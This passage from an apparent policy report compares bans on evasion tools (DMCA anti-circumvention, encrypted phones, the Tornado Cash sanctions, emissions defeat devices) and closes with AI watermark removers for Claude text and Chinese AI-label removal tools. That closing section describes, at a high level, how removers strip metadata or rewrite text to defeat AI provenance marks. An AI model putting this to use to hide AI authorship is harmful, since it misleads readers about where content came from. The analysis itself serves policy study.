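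On 2 August 2024 the same appeals court rejected the broad challenges in an opinion by Judge Pillard, summarised in the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2024). Section 1201 mostly forbids conduct, such as breaking encryption or selling a device, and the plaintiffs hadn't shown that it blocked enough protected speech to justify striking down the whole law. The court also rejected the argument that the exemption process was a form of censorship.

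An American ban on watermark removers would therefore probably survive a general free-speech challenge if it targeted working tools. The ruling doesn't settle how such a ban would apply to a researcher who publishes attack code alongside a paper.

### Section 1202 and the words "made by AI"

Section 1202, another part of the DMCA, is less relevant to AI marks than it first looks. It forbids removing information from a work, but it covers only "copyright management information", which includes the title, the names of the author and copyright owner, and the terms for using the work. It also doesn't ban tools, so the maker of a metadata remover would be liable only for its own conduct or its customers' conduct.

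A copyright owner who sues over removal has to prove that the defendant intentionally removed the information, or distributed the work knowing that someone had removed the information without permission. The owner must also prove that the defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that this would cause, help or hide copyright infringement.

Many claims fail on the second requirement. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), photographers sued a company whose software removed metadata from their pictures of houses for sale. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the company because the photographers had no evidence that it knew removing the metadata would lead to infringement. Social networks that strip metadata from uploads could make the same defence.

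A mark that only identifies a work as AI-made probably isn't copyright management information, because it doesn't name an author or owner or set any terms. The work may also have no copyright to infringe, since an appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that copyright requires a human author. Signed metadata that includes a photographer's name fits the definition better, but the photographer would still have to connect its removal to infringement.

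Recent cases have mostly been about training AI models. In February 2025 a New York judge let the news site The Intercept pursue a claim that OpenAI had stripped authors' names and copyright notices from its articles while preparing training data. But on 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected a section 1202 claim by programmers who had sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that AI systems produced code similar to theirs without the copyright notices (Mullin, 2026, *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*). Mullin was writing for the EFF, which had filed a brief against the claim.

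Congress could add AI marks to the information that section 1202 protects, but that alone would change little because claimants would still have to show a link to copyright infringement. The section would not cover a fake news photograph whose maker had copied nobody's work. The COPIED Act would avoid this problem because its test is deception, not infringement.

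## What happened when governments went after tools that hide evidence?

Anti-forensics is the use of software or services to erase, disguise or scatter the traces investigators rely on. A disk wiper overwrites deleted files so nobody can recover them. Some encrypted phones can delete their messages when sent a remote command, and a cryptocurrency mixer hides where a payment came from.

Most legal systems punish people for destroying evidence but don't restrict the tools they use. The main US law, section 1519 of the federal criminal code, makes it a crime to knowingly destroy, conceal or falsify a record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" a federal investigation. It can apply before an investigation starts if the person expects one, and the maximum sentence is 20 years. Congress passed it in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client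 Enron.

In 2008, David Kernell, a student in Tennessee, broke into the email account of Sarah Palin, a candidate for vice-president. Fearing the FBI, he cleared his browsing history, uninstalled a browser and ran a program that tidies a hard disk and overwrites some deleted data in the process. Millions of other people had the same tools on their computers. A jury convicted him under section 1519, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2012.

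Shops sell disk-wiping software openly because people have lawful reasons to use it, such as keeping the buyer of their old laptop from reading their tax returns. The law sometimes requires erasure. US businesses must dispose of credit reports so that strangers can't read them, and people in the EU can often demand that a company delete their data.

A ban on using tools that hide evidence is hard to enforce because a good wipe can remove the evidence of both the wipe and the original crime. Prosecutors also have to prove intent. Governments therefore went after the suppliers of encrypted phones and cryptocurrency mixers.

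### Encrypted phones

Phantom Secure, a Canadian company, sold BlackBerry phones with the cameras and microphones removed. Customers paid thousands of dollars a year to send one another encrypted messages, and the company would wipe a phone remotely if the police seized it.

Selling encrypted phones is legal in the United States, so prosecutors charged Phantom Secure's chief executive, Vincent Ramos, with a racketeering conspiracy. They had to show that he knowingly took part in an enterprise that helped people traffic drugs and obstruct justice. Undercover officers posing as traffickers recorded him saying that the company had made its phones with drug trafficking in mind. Ramos pleaded guilty in 2018, so no jury decided how much a seller has to know about customers' crimes to be convicted. He agreed to forfeit $80 million, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2019.

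In March 2021 the same prosecutors' office brought a similar charge against Jean-François Eap, the head of Sky Global, another Canadian phone company. Prosecutors alleged that Sky avoided asking what its customers did so it could deny knowing about it. Eap denied wrongdoing and said the company prohibited criminal use. A case like this is much harder to prove than one against a seller who boasts to an undercover officer.

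Police concentrated on the customers of EncroChat, a phone network popular with European drug gangs. In 2020 French investigators got into its servers and, with Dutch colleagues, spent more than two months reading messages from the network, which had about 60,000 users. By June 2023 Europol, the EU's police agency, had counted 6,558 arrests. Courts could convict the users of their own crimes without deciding what EncroChat's sellers knew.

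Many EncroChat customers moved to Sky. After police broke into Sky's network too, many of its customers moved to Anom, a service the FBI was secretly running. A developer who had sold Phantom Secure phones had offered the FBI his new device after that company closed. Anom's active users roughly tripled, to about 9,000, in the months after the Sky charges. Police made more than 800 arrests when they revealed the operation in June 2021. By 2024 Europol was describing a fragmented market in which criminals spread their messages across smaller services and ordinary apps.

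Closing these companies didn't end the demand for their phones. The police gained most when they could read the messages, which a ban on sales would not have let them do.

The Australian state of New South Wales has since banned possession of some of these phones. Its 2022 law covers devices designed for criminal communication, but only if the holder has one in order to commit or assist serious crime. An ordinary phone with an encrypted messaging app remains legal.

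### How a mixer hides a payment

Anyone can see every payment on Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency network. Tornado Cash, launched in 2019, let people hide the link between the account that paid money in and the account that took it out.

Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025) describes shared pools that each accept one fixed amount, such as 1 or 10 ether (ETH), the network's currency. A user who deposits 1 ETH keeps a secret code. Later the user proves they know a valid code without revealing which deposit it belongs to, and the pool pays 1 ETH into a new account. The pools are smart contracts, programs that run on the network by themselves.

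A new account has no money for network fees, and funding it from the old account would reveal the link between them. Users can instead pay a middleman, called a relayer, to submit the withdrawal for them (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025, *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*).

The mixer also needs many users. An observer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing whose money is leaving a pool of 1,000 deposits from different people, but knows for certain if the pool holds only one deposit.

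### The 2022 sanctions

In May 2022, OFAC, the US Treasury office that runs sanctions, blacklisted Blender.io, a mixer that was a business with people in charge. On 8 August it blacklisted Tornado Cash, whose developers, by contrast, had in 2020 given up the power to change or stop its main contracts. Americans could no longer legally use Tornado Cash.

The Treasury said people had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash, some of it stolen by North Korean hackers. That figure appears to include legitimate deposits as well. *The TOP Takeover*, by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, gives more than $7 billion as the total of all deposits up to mid-2022. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) cites a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which estimated that about 70% of the volume before the sanctions was not illicit.

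### How far use fell

Use of Tornado Cash fell steeply, though estimates vary with the measure and the period:

| Source | What fell | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| New York Fed staff study | Average weekly transactions on Ethereum, up to December 2023 | 72% |
| Cristodaro and colleagues | Weekly transactions on each of three networks, within a month | More than 90% |
| Wu and Bear | Daily transactions on the main version | 97% |
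| Chainalysis, an analytics company | Money paid in, over the first 30 days | 68% |

The sanctions almost certainly caused most of the decline, because use of Tornado Cash dropped sharply on three networks in the week they were announced. Cryptocurrency prices had already slumped that summer, which may explain some of it. The New York Fed study is *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), and the Chainalysis figure comes from Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*.

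The mixer remained usable for those who stayed. Brownworth and colleagues found that after an initial rush of withdrawals, deposits gradually refilled the pools. The average balance of every pool except the one for 100 ETH deposits was higher after the sanctions than before. Cristodaro and colleagues report that balances kept falling even after the sanctions ended. That is probably wrong, at least for Ethereum, because Wu and Bear found that balances grew, and so did *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, an analysis by the data company Bitquery.

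The users who left seem to have been disproportionately law-abiding. According to Wu and Bear, about 14% of depositors before the sanctions had received their money from large exchanges, which generally check customers' identities. Afterwards the share was under 3%. They also cite a study that found that attackers still used Tornado Cash in 78% of Ethereum-related security incidents up to mid-2025.

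CoinDesk's *Tornado Cash Trading Volumes Nosedived 90% After U.S. Sanctions* (2023) reported that North Korean hackers had mostly moved from Tornado Cash to other mixers. They may have found it less useful once fewer people were using it, or worried that exchanges would refuse money that had passed through it.

The sanctions may also have discouraged people from using privacy tools that remained legal. Average daily transactions across all of Ethereum's privacy services fell by 48%, a drop that Wu and Bear attribute to legal uncertainty. But that figure includes Tornado Cash, so it doesn't show how much use of the other services fell.

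Railgun's share of mixer transactions on Ethereum's main network grew from 13% in 2022 to about 70% in 2025. In 2023 it began checking deposits against lists of accounts linked to hacks, scams and sanctions, so users could show an exchange that their money had passed the check without revealing their other payments. Railgun's growth suggests that many people were willing to accept some screening in return for privacy, although they had to trust the companies that kept the lists.

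### Which intermediaries cooperated

Nobody could switch off Tornado Cash's contracts, but most people reached them through a website or a relayer. The main websites closed, and some exchanges blocked payments connected with it. Three of the largest relayers stopped within days, and seven of the ten largest never returned, according to Bitquery.

Circle, the company that issues the digital dollar USDC, froze the USDC at the blacklisted addresses. It could do so because it controls USDC, but no company has that power over ETH. Bitquery found that the pools for digital dollars went two years without a deposit, while the ETH pools stayed in use.

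GitHub removed the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts, although OFAC hadn't specifically banned publishing the code. Matthew Green, who later lost the challenge to section 1201, put the code back online for his students with the EFF's support. In September 2022 OFAC confirmed that Americans could publish, discuss and teach the code, and GitHub restored it.

The companies that process Ethereum transactions were slower to react. Builders assemble transactions into blocks, the batches that update the public record, and proposers choose which block to add next. Brownworth and colleagues tracked whether these companies handled Tornado Cash transactions. The researchers called refusing them "cooperation" rather than "compliance" because they couldn't tell which companies had to obey American law.

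In the first year of the sanctions, the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose. But after a Texas judge upheld the sanctions in August 2023, builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped including those transactions. Nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that Brownworth and colleagues traced to large builders then went through one company, Titan Builder. Some builders had apparently been waiting to see whether the sanctions were lawful.

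The two largest proposers, which handled about 40% of blocks, kept accepting blocks with Tornado Cash transactions. Brownworth and colleagues concluded that the proposers' motive was philosophical. Money doesn't seem to have been the reason, since those blocks paid 15 to 23% less in priority fees, the extra that users offer for faster processing. But the transactions depended heavily on one builder, which might have stopped handling them too if the authorities had pressed it.

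### The appeal ruling and the delisting

Six people who had used Tornado Cash sued the Treasury. The sanctions law let OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, block property in which a foreign person or organisation had an interest. A Texas judge found that Tornado Cash's governing group had such an interest because the smart contracts earned it revenue, according to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*.

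On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The judges reasoned that property is something a person can own, which includes the right to keep others from using it. More than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a procedure that permanently gave up control of the contracts, as Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) explains. Because nobody could own the contracts or stop others from using them, the court held that they were not property. It also rejected the argument that they were "contracts" or "services" under OFAC's definitions, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

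The ruling covers only code that nobody can change. If a developer can still alter or stop a program, the government has a better argument that someone owns it. The judges acknowledged that their decision meant some dangerous technology could not be sanctioned, but said it was up to Congress to update the law.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025 but kept one co-founder, Roman Semenov, on it. The Treasury said it removed Tornado Cash at its own discretion and did not concede that the ruling required it to, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. The Texas judge later declared the sanctions unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing them.

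### What came back

The court ruling alone didn't bring users back. Bitquery found activity was lowest in the first months of 2025. In April, the first full month after the delisting, deposits rose by 69% and the number of depositing accounts by 134%. People seem to have paid more attention to the official list than to the court's decision on whether it was lawful.

Cristodaro and colleagues found no real rebound, but their data ended in June 2025. By August 2026 the yearly number of deposits was about 6% above its old peak, according to Bitquery, while the mixer's number of users was still a third lower. More than a third of deposits since the delisting went into the smallest pool, compared with a sixth before the sanctions. The hundred largest depositors supplied 42% of the money, up from 24%.

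Some of the record activity came from crime. On 23 July 2026 a hacker who had robbed the trading platform Drift sent $44 million through Tornado Cash in under two hours, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says*.

Tornado Cash has also lost market share to competitors. It handled about half of all cryptocurrency mixing before the sanctions and about 16% soon afterwards. TRM Labs found that Tornado Cash's share passed 40% in late 2025 but was just over 20% in the first half of 2026.

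### Prosecuting the developers

The sanctions ruling didn't protect Tornado Cash's developers. Dutch police arrested one of them, Alexey Pertsev, within days of the blacklisting. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. It rejected the argument that he was not responsible for software that ran by itself. Pertsev appealed.

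In New York, prosecutors charged another co-founder, Roman Storm, arguing that he profited from Tornado Cash and kept running the website most customers used, even though he knew hackers were among them. Storm's lawyers replied that he never held anyone's money and could not stop the contracts. In August 2025, a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but couldn't agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and violate sanctions. The case was still unresolved in June 2026, according to TRM Labs.

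The evidence against the founders of Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin mixing service, was much stronger. According to the IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025), Keonne Rodriguez described mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin" in a private message, and William Hill recommended the service on a criminal forum to someone who wanted to clean "dirty BTC". Both men pleaded guilty to a conspiracy involving money they knew came from crime.

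In November 2025 a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years and Hill to four, and fined each $250,000. They also forfeited about $6.4 million in fees. Prosecutors had traced $237 million in criminal proceeds through Samourai, less than 12% of the more than $2 billion it handled. The founders' messages therefore mattered more than the proportion of criminal customers.

Samourai also depended on servers, which the authorities seized with Iceland's help, according to The Record's *Samourai Wallet crypto mixer founders sentenced*. The seizure stopped the original service, but anonymous programmers later used the wallet's published code to release their own version.

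Prosecutions of cryptocurrency mixers have become less common. In April 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors to stop pursuing mixers for what their users do. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Mixer Co-Founder Gets Four Years in Money-Laundering Case* (2025) called the Samourai case one of the rare cryptocurrency prosecutions under President Trump. Earlier convictions still stand. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

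### Privacy and the prosecutors' reply

People have good reasons to hide payments on a public ledger. Without a mixer, an employee paid in cryptocurrency may reveal their salary and spending to anyone who knows their account. One plaintiff who sued the Treasury had used Tornado Cash to hide a donation to Ukraine because he feared retaliation from Russian hackers. The Heritage Foundation's *Ending the Treasury Department’s Regulatory Overreach on Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* argues that OFAC exceeded the power Congress had given it when it sanctioned a service with many lawful uses.

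The plaintiffs also argued that the sanctions violated their right to free speech. The Texas judge ruled that the First Amendment protects donating to a cause but not using a particular service to do it. The Fifth Circuit decided the case on the meaning of "property", so it left the constitutional question open. Courts had already treated code as speech, but the sanctions restricted transactions more directly than they restricted the publication of code.

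Prosecutors reply that mixers have victims. After the Samourai sentences, Nicolas Roos, the acting head of the Manhattan prosecutors' office, said that laundering services make it "virtually impossible" for people to recover stolen money. That is a strong argument for punishing someone who invites thieves to use a service, but a weaker one for forbidding everyone to use a tool, especially if most of the money passing through it is lawful.

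### When nobody runs the software

A government can't fine a program or order it to stop, but the Tornado Cash sanctions worked for a while because the program depended on other people. Some relayers quit because they feared prosecution, and each user who left made the remaining users easier to trace. A watermark remover that runs on the user's own computer doesn't depend on relayers or other users, so the same sanctions would probably reduce its use much less.

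Having an identifiable operator makes a tool easier to regulate only if authorities can reach that operator. Garantex, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Russia, had managers and offices, but its average monthly receipts more than doubled after OFAC blacklisted it in April 2022, according to Blockworks. It kept running until March 2025, when American and European authorities seized its website and servers. Much of its business soon moved to a successor called Grinex.

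## What did bans on emission defeat devices achieve?

An emissions defeat device is hardware or software that switches off a vehicle's pollution controls or hides their removal from its diagnostic system. The Clean Air Act bans the trade in these devices, and the government has unusually good figures on how many people bought them despite the ban.

A modern diesel pickup has filters that trap soot and catalysts that break down nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. The truck's computer checks these controls and turns on a warning light if they fail. The most common defeat device is a "tune", a file that reprograms the engine. A "delete tune" lets the owner replace the filters and catalysts with a hollow pipe without the warning light coming on. Owners do this to avoid the cost of maintaining the controls, get more power or save fuel. EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup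 Trucks* (2020) describes tests in which trucks without the controls emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxides and 15 to 40 times as much particle pollution as trucks with them.

### Volkswagen and the add-on sellers

Volkswagen built its diesel cars with engine software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. The company pleaded guilty in 2017, paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and agreed to another $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. It also had to offer American owners a buyback or a repair.

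"No single corporation" is responsible for add-on devices, as a news report quoted in SEJ's *Illegal Tampering by Diesel Pickup Owners Is Worsening Pollution* put it. EPA counted 32 manufacturers of delete tunes, which reached drivers through distributors, websites and repair shops. Drivers who have paid for a delete tune also want to keep it, whereas many Volkswagen buyers were glad to hand back their cars because they hadn't known that the cars contained defeat devices.

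An AI company that secretly let paying customers switch off its watermark would be like Volkswagen, easy for regulators to find and with a lot to lose. Sellers of watermark removers are more like the companies that make engine tunes to defeat emission controls.

### Half a million pickups

EPA estimated that between 2009 and 2019 owners removed the emission controls from more than 550,000 large diesel pickups, about 15% of those originally sold with such controls. Over their lifetimes, these trucks would emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 5,000 tons of particles. The extra nitrogen oxides would equal the output of more than 9 million pickups with working controls.

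EPA based the estimate on sales records. It counted each sale of a delete tune as one altered truck, because a tune normally works on only one vehicle. The records accounted for 352,109 trucks directly. Where EPA had figures from only some of a product's distributors, it assumed those figures covered 25%, 50% or 75% of sales and scaled them up.

The 352,109 confirmed sales, equal to about 9% of the pickups, are a safer minimum than the total, because the scaling used to reach the total could be wrong in either direction. An EPA official called the total "the floor" in The Day's *550,000 pickups are cheating on diesel emissions*. Its omissions include 12 product lines without sales figures, trucks with only some of their controls disabled, and all heavier trucks. EPA said that the report was not an estimate of how common tampering was nationwide.

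Congress banned the sale of defeat devices in 1990. According to The Day, many retailers still advertised them openly online and often avoided penalties, partly because agencies such as the EPA had limited resources.

About half of the tampering happened by the time a truck was three years old, although EPA could only estimate the trucks' ages. The cost of repairing worn-out parts is therefore unlikely to have been most owners' reason for tampering.

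### The enforcement drive

In 2020, during President Trump's first term, the EPA made defeat devices a national enforcement priority. It focused on manufacturers and sellers, and encouraged states to deal with drivers.

Over the next four fiscal years, EPA completed 172 civil cases, with penalties of $55.5 million, according to its *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*. It also completed 17 criminal cases, which brought $5.6 million in penalties and a combined 54 months in prison, an average of about three months per case.

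The civil cases stopped some sellers, including Flo~Pro, an exhaust maker, and Thunder Diesel, which had to halt sales of defeat devices and pay $1.6 million. It is much less clear whether fewer people altered their trucks, because EPA reported cases and fines and doesn't seem to have repeated its 2020 count of altered trucks. Under President Biden, EPA dropped defeat devices from its priorities for 2024 to 2027 and returned them to ordinary enforcement. SEMA News' *Aftermarket Defeat Devices Removed From EPA's Top Enforcement Priorities List* described this as recognition of the industry's "commitment to emissions compliance". SEMA represents companies that make and sell car parts, so it had reason to read the decision that way.

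The fines were probably too small to deter the largest sellers. The table shows five cases that Guillén (2026) describes in *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics*.

| Seller | Scale | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Aaron Rudolf | Over 250,000 devices | $7 million civil penalty and $3 million in criminal fines, including his company's share |
| Joshua Davis | "Tens of thousands" of devices | Probation, a $50,000 fine and a $600,000 civil settlement |
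| Matt Geouge | Over 14,000 devices | One year in prison, a $1.3 million civil penalty and $1.2 million owed to the tax authorities |
| Barry Pierce | Hundreds of vehicles; one company took in $14 million in less than two years | Four months in prison and a $1 million fine, shared with his businesses |
| Jonathan Achtemeier | Hundreds of vehicles; $5 million gross profit | Four months in prison and a $25,000 fine |

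Rudolf and his company owed about $40 for each device. The maximum civil penalty in 2020 was $4,819 per device. At that rate, the total would have been over a billion dollars, which EPA could hardly have collected from a parts shop. Geouge kept selling after EPA warned him in 2015. For people making this much money, the prospect of prison probably mattered more than the fines.

Some sellers altered trucks remotely. Ryan and Wade LaLone, two brothers in Michigan, modified diesel engines this way from 2015 to 2018, and the work made up 70% of Ryan LaLone's business. By then, part of the trade already looked more like selling software than car parts.

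### Race cars

Racers and tuners complain that the ban covers lawful competition cars. Many race cars begin as road cars, and their owners remove the emission controls to save weight or gain power. The Drive's *Feds Won't Pursue Criminal Charges Against Tuners for OBDII Tampering Anymore* (2026) describes shop owners' anger at penalties for selling parts marked "off-road-use only".

SEMA has campaigned since 2016 for the Recognizing the Protection of Motorsports (RPM) Act, which would let people turn a road car into a dedicated race car and let companies make and sell the parts for it. Several Congresses ended without passing the bill.

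EPA holds that the Clean Air Act does not exempt road cars converted for racing. But in its 2020 enforcement policy, it said that it would consider whether an owner used the vehicle only for competition, and that its main concern was companies whose products ended up on public roads, not racers.

This reassures drivers more than manufacturers, because a company that sells parts to racers still depends on the agency choosing not to enforce the ban. A bank or insurer may not want to rely on that. Exemptions from section 1201 leave toolmakers with a similar problem.

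Still, racing can't explain most of the trade. EPA, whose estimate covered heavy pickups, found sales of defeat devices in about 83% of American counties. Sellers can print "off-road use only" on a label at no cost, and they have good reason to do so whoever their customers are. An exemption that relied on the label alone would cover almost every seller.

Makers of ordinary performance parts are safer if they have them certified by California's air regulator, because EPA accepts that certification as evidence that a part doesn't raise emissions. But in a June 2026 memo on vehicle repairs, President Trump complained that this was the only certification process EPA recognised as sufficient, according to *Trump directs rollback of emissions penalties for those who fix cars* (Marquette, 2026). A ban with a certification route costs honest companies less if testing is quick and affordable.

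### eBay and EZ Lynk

In September 2023 the Justice Department sued eBay on EPA's behalf over "hundreds of thousands of products", including defeat devices, pesticides and paint removers that outside sellers had listed on the site (National Law Review, *DOJ Moves for Voluntary Dismissal of Its Appeal*, 2025).

A federal judge in New York dismissed the case against eBay on 30 September 2024. According to *EPA Drops Suit Against eBay* (2025) by Sidley, a law firm that has represented eBay, the company won on two grounds. Under the Clean Air Act, eBay had neither sold the defeat devices nor caused their sale. It was also immune under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. The judge found that eBay's help with listings did not materially contribute to their content.

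Better drafting could have solved only the first problem. According to Bergeson & Campbell, the judge accepted that the paint remover law's ban on distributing certain products could cover eBay. Section 230 still barred that claim. If the US banned watermark removers, Section 230 could also block civil cases brought by the government against marketplaces or code hosts. It does not block federal criminal prosecutions, but prosecutors would have to prove a crime.

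The government filed a notice of appeal in November 2024. After the change of president, it asked for more time, calling the issues "significant", and on 24 April 2025 it dropped the appeal. The ruling stands, but as one trial judge's decision it doesn't bind other courts.

The government did continue a similar case against EZ Lynk, which sells a device that connects to a vehicle's computer. Prosecutors said that drivers used the device to install delete tunes written by other companies. EZ Lynk replied that it sold only a wireless interface and a phone app, and a trial judge decided that Section 230 protected the company.

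On 20 August 2025 an appeals court disagreed, finding that the government had adequately alleged that EZ Lynk "directly and materially contributed to" the illegal software (Sidley, *Second Circuit Clarifies Scope of Communications Decency Act Immunity*, 2025). The court allowed the case to continue without deciding whether the allegations were true. The EFF and two technology industry groups had supported EZ Lynk (McBrien, *Sanity Prevails*, 2025). A company that splits an evasion tool into a neutral-looking device and somebody else's software may therefore still be liable if the government can show that it helped with both.

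### From prosecutions to pardons

In November 2025 President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had spent seven months in prison. Lake had admitted conspiring to disable the emissions controls on at least 344 heavy trucks, according to Jalopnik's *Trump Pardons Diesel Tuner Convicted Of Violating The Clean Air Act*.

In January 2026 Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered prosecutors to stop bringing criminal cases over the sale of defeat devices and to drop pending ones. CBS News reported that the order could affect more than a dozen cases and over 20 investigations. The order was based on an argument from the appeal of Tracy Coiteux, a convicted shop owner. Her lawyers said that the Clean Air Act did not require anyone to maintain a vehicle's diagnostic software, so tampering with it could only be a civil offence. An internal EPA memo rejected this argument on the grounds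 that Congress wanted vehicles to stay clean in everyday use, not only when new.

The Justice Department publicly called the change an exercise of "enforcement discretion", according to E&E News' *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’*. A later administration could reverse it. The usual time limit for prosecuting federal crimes is five years, so an administration that took office in January 2029 could still prosecute someone for a sale made today.

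The retreat also affected cases that had already been decided. In March 2026 a court ended the probation of Rudolf's company, Rudy's Performance Parts, and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines. The government did not oppose this, according to the company's lawyers (Sidley, 2026).

On 3 July Trump announced pardons for six people who he said were in prison, or headed there, for "fixing their car". Fortune (2026) reported that the White House list had nine Clean Air Act cases. It included all five sellers in the table and the LaLone brothers, and at least four of the nine had received probation rather than prison. Trump blamed the Biden administration for the prosecutions, although the enforcement drive had begun in his first term. On 3 December he granted clemency to 63 more people. Nine of them, including Coiteux, had Clean Air Act convictions, according to *Trump grants pardons, commutations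 to 63 individuals* (2026), an ABC News report carried by KJLH.

Civil penalties remain possible. Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won’t pursue jail time for diesel deleting* puts them at $4,527 per device. That figure must be out of date, because EPA's was already higher in 2020. Trump's June memo told EPA to give low priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to restore their own vehicles to their original condition. The memo's literal wording doesn't protect someone who sells delete tunes, because a delete tune alters a vehicle from its original condition.

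In July EPA also proposed to end "derates", in which a diesel engine loses power if the truck runs out of the fluid its catalyst needs. Truckers dislike derates because a faulty sensor can drastically slow a truck that otherwise works. In NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), eight environmental groups objected that ending derates would encourage tampering. They calculated that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, the country would emit an extra 2.4 to 4.3 million tons of nitrogen oxides by 2055. The 2% is an assumption rather than a forecast, but the calculation shows how much the rules rely on automatic enforcement.

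The wording of the ban hasn't changed, but a seller who faced prison in 2024 now faces at most a civil penalty, and the government has shown little interest in pursuing the trade. Enforcement of Section 1201 depends less on politics because film studios and game companies can sue violators themselves.

The Clean Air Act has some protection of this kind too. Many states have their own tampering laws, and a presidential pardon doesn't cover state crimes. Private groups can also sue. Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment sued the stars of the television show *Diesel Brothers* over altered trucks, and in 2020 a judge ordered the defendants to pay more than $800,000. An appeals court upheld much of the ruling the next year but told the lower court to reconsider the penalties. The group could sue because its members breathed the air that the trucks polluted.

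## Can a ban on watermark removers be enforced?

Anthropic's commitment to watermark Claude's text took effect on 2 August 2026, and within days developers had released programs to remove the mark. Guillaume Meyer built the first version of his remover, which Edwards thought lawful under the AI Act, in about five hours, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*. The remover soon had more than 14,000 stars on GitHub, though stars are bookmarks and measure interest rather than use. American Google searches for "AI watermark remover" rose by 60% in a week, but the starting volume is unknown.

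Meyer told Business Insider that he supported content attribution, but that a watermark "treats authorship as a binary thing". Sabrina Ramonov, an AI educator who released her own free remover, wrote that watermarks "punish normal users, not bad actors". Ansh Aneja, a developer in Tokyo, said an early version of his remover had gained 8,500 users in a day, a figure Business Insider could not verify.

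Almost none of the makers could show that their tools worked. They had no detector to test them against, according to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026), which summarizes Bleeping Computer's reporting. Many of the tools focused on easier tasks, such as deleting metadata and hidden characters. But Anthropic says its watermark adds no hidden characters, so deleting them doesn't affect it. Removing the watermark requires rewriting the text, and Meyer admitted that this part of his program didn't work yet. Within a week, The Next Web described a version that did rewrite the text, though still without a guarantee.

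Some early removers may have had no watermark to remove. News outlets reported that Anthropic began marking text on 2 August, but on 14 August the company was still describing what "future Claude models" would do.

On 3 December, the day after the EU's deadline for older systems, Anthropic listed 19 models as watermarked, including several from before August. On six of the older ones, the watermark may be unreliable under some settings. In August the company had promised a free detector that anyone could use, but text detection was still in private preview. Independent researchers can apply for access, so someone outside Anthropic could now test the removers properly, but ordinary customers still have to rely on the seller's claim that a remover works.

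### China's ban in practice

China's ban on supplying removal tools, in effect since September 2025, is the only one with a record worth examining. In February 2026 Yu Yonghe, who heads a technical bureau at the internet regulator, promised firm action against people who provide "tools that undermine AI labeling", as translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. On 30 April the regulator opened a four-month campaign against abuses of AI. Its priority targets included tutorials on removing labels and the supply of removal tools, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's Chinese-language investigation *A Few Yuan Wipes the Watermark From an AI Image* (2026).

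Nearly two months into that campaign, the newspaper's reporters searched a second-hand marketplace for phrases such as "remove AI" and found dozens of tools, mostly priced between 1 and 10 yuan (less than $2). One tutorial led to an app that looked like a teleprompter but offered label removal to members for 19.8 yuan a month.

The reporters then generated pictures of handmade jewellery and posted them under an invented brand without declaring that they had used AI. Every platform they tried labelled the original pictures within ten minutes. After they ran the same pictures through the tools, the labels no longer appeared, even on a picture that had carried a visible "AI-generated" mark. The brand gained a few followers, and somebody asked how to buy the earrings.

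These tools were crude. Zheng Jianpeng, the technical director of a security compliance company in Shenzhen, told the newspaper that a proper hidden watermark would survive them. The tools worked because platforms mostly look for AI labels in the metadata, since examining every upload closely would be expensive and slow. Yu says the labels are fragile because the government chose metadata over watermarks to accommodate smaller platforms, many of which couldn't have handled watermarks, and did not require platforms to detect unlabelled AI content.

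The evidence from China therefore concerns a ban that protects a weak mark. If platforms checked more closely, many of the ten-yuan tools would fail without any arrests, at least until the sellers improved them.

The figures below on the Chinese regulator's enforcement come from TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) and two official Xinhua notices in Chinese, *Cyberspace Administration Carries Out Phase One of Campaign Against AI Abuses* (2026) and *Cyberspace Administration Carries Out Phase Two of Campaign Against AI Abuses* (2026).

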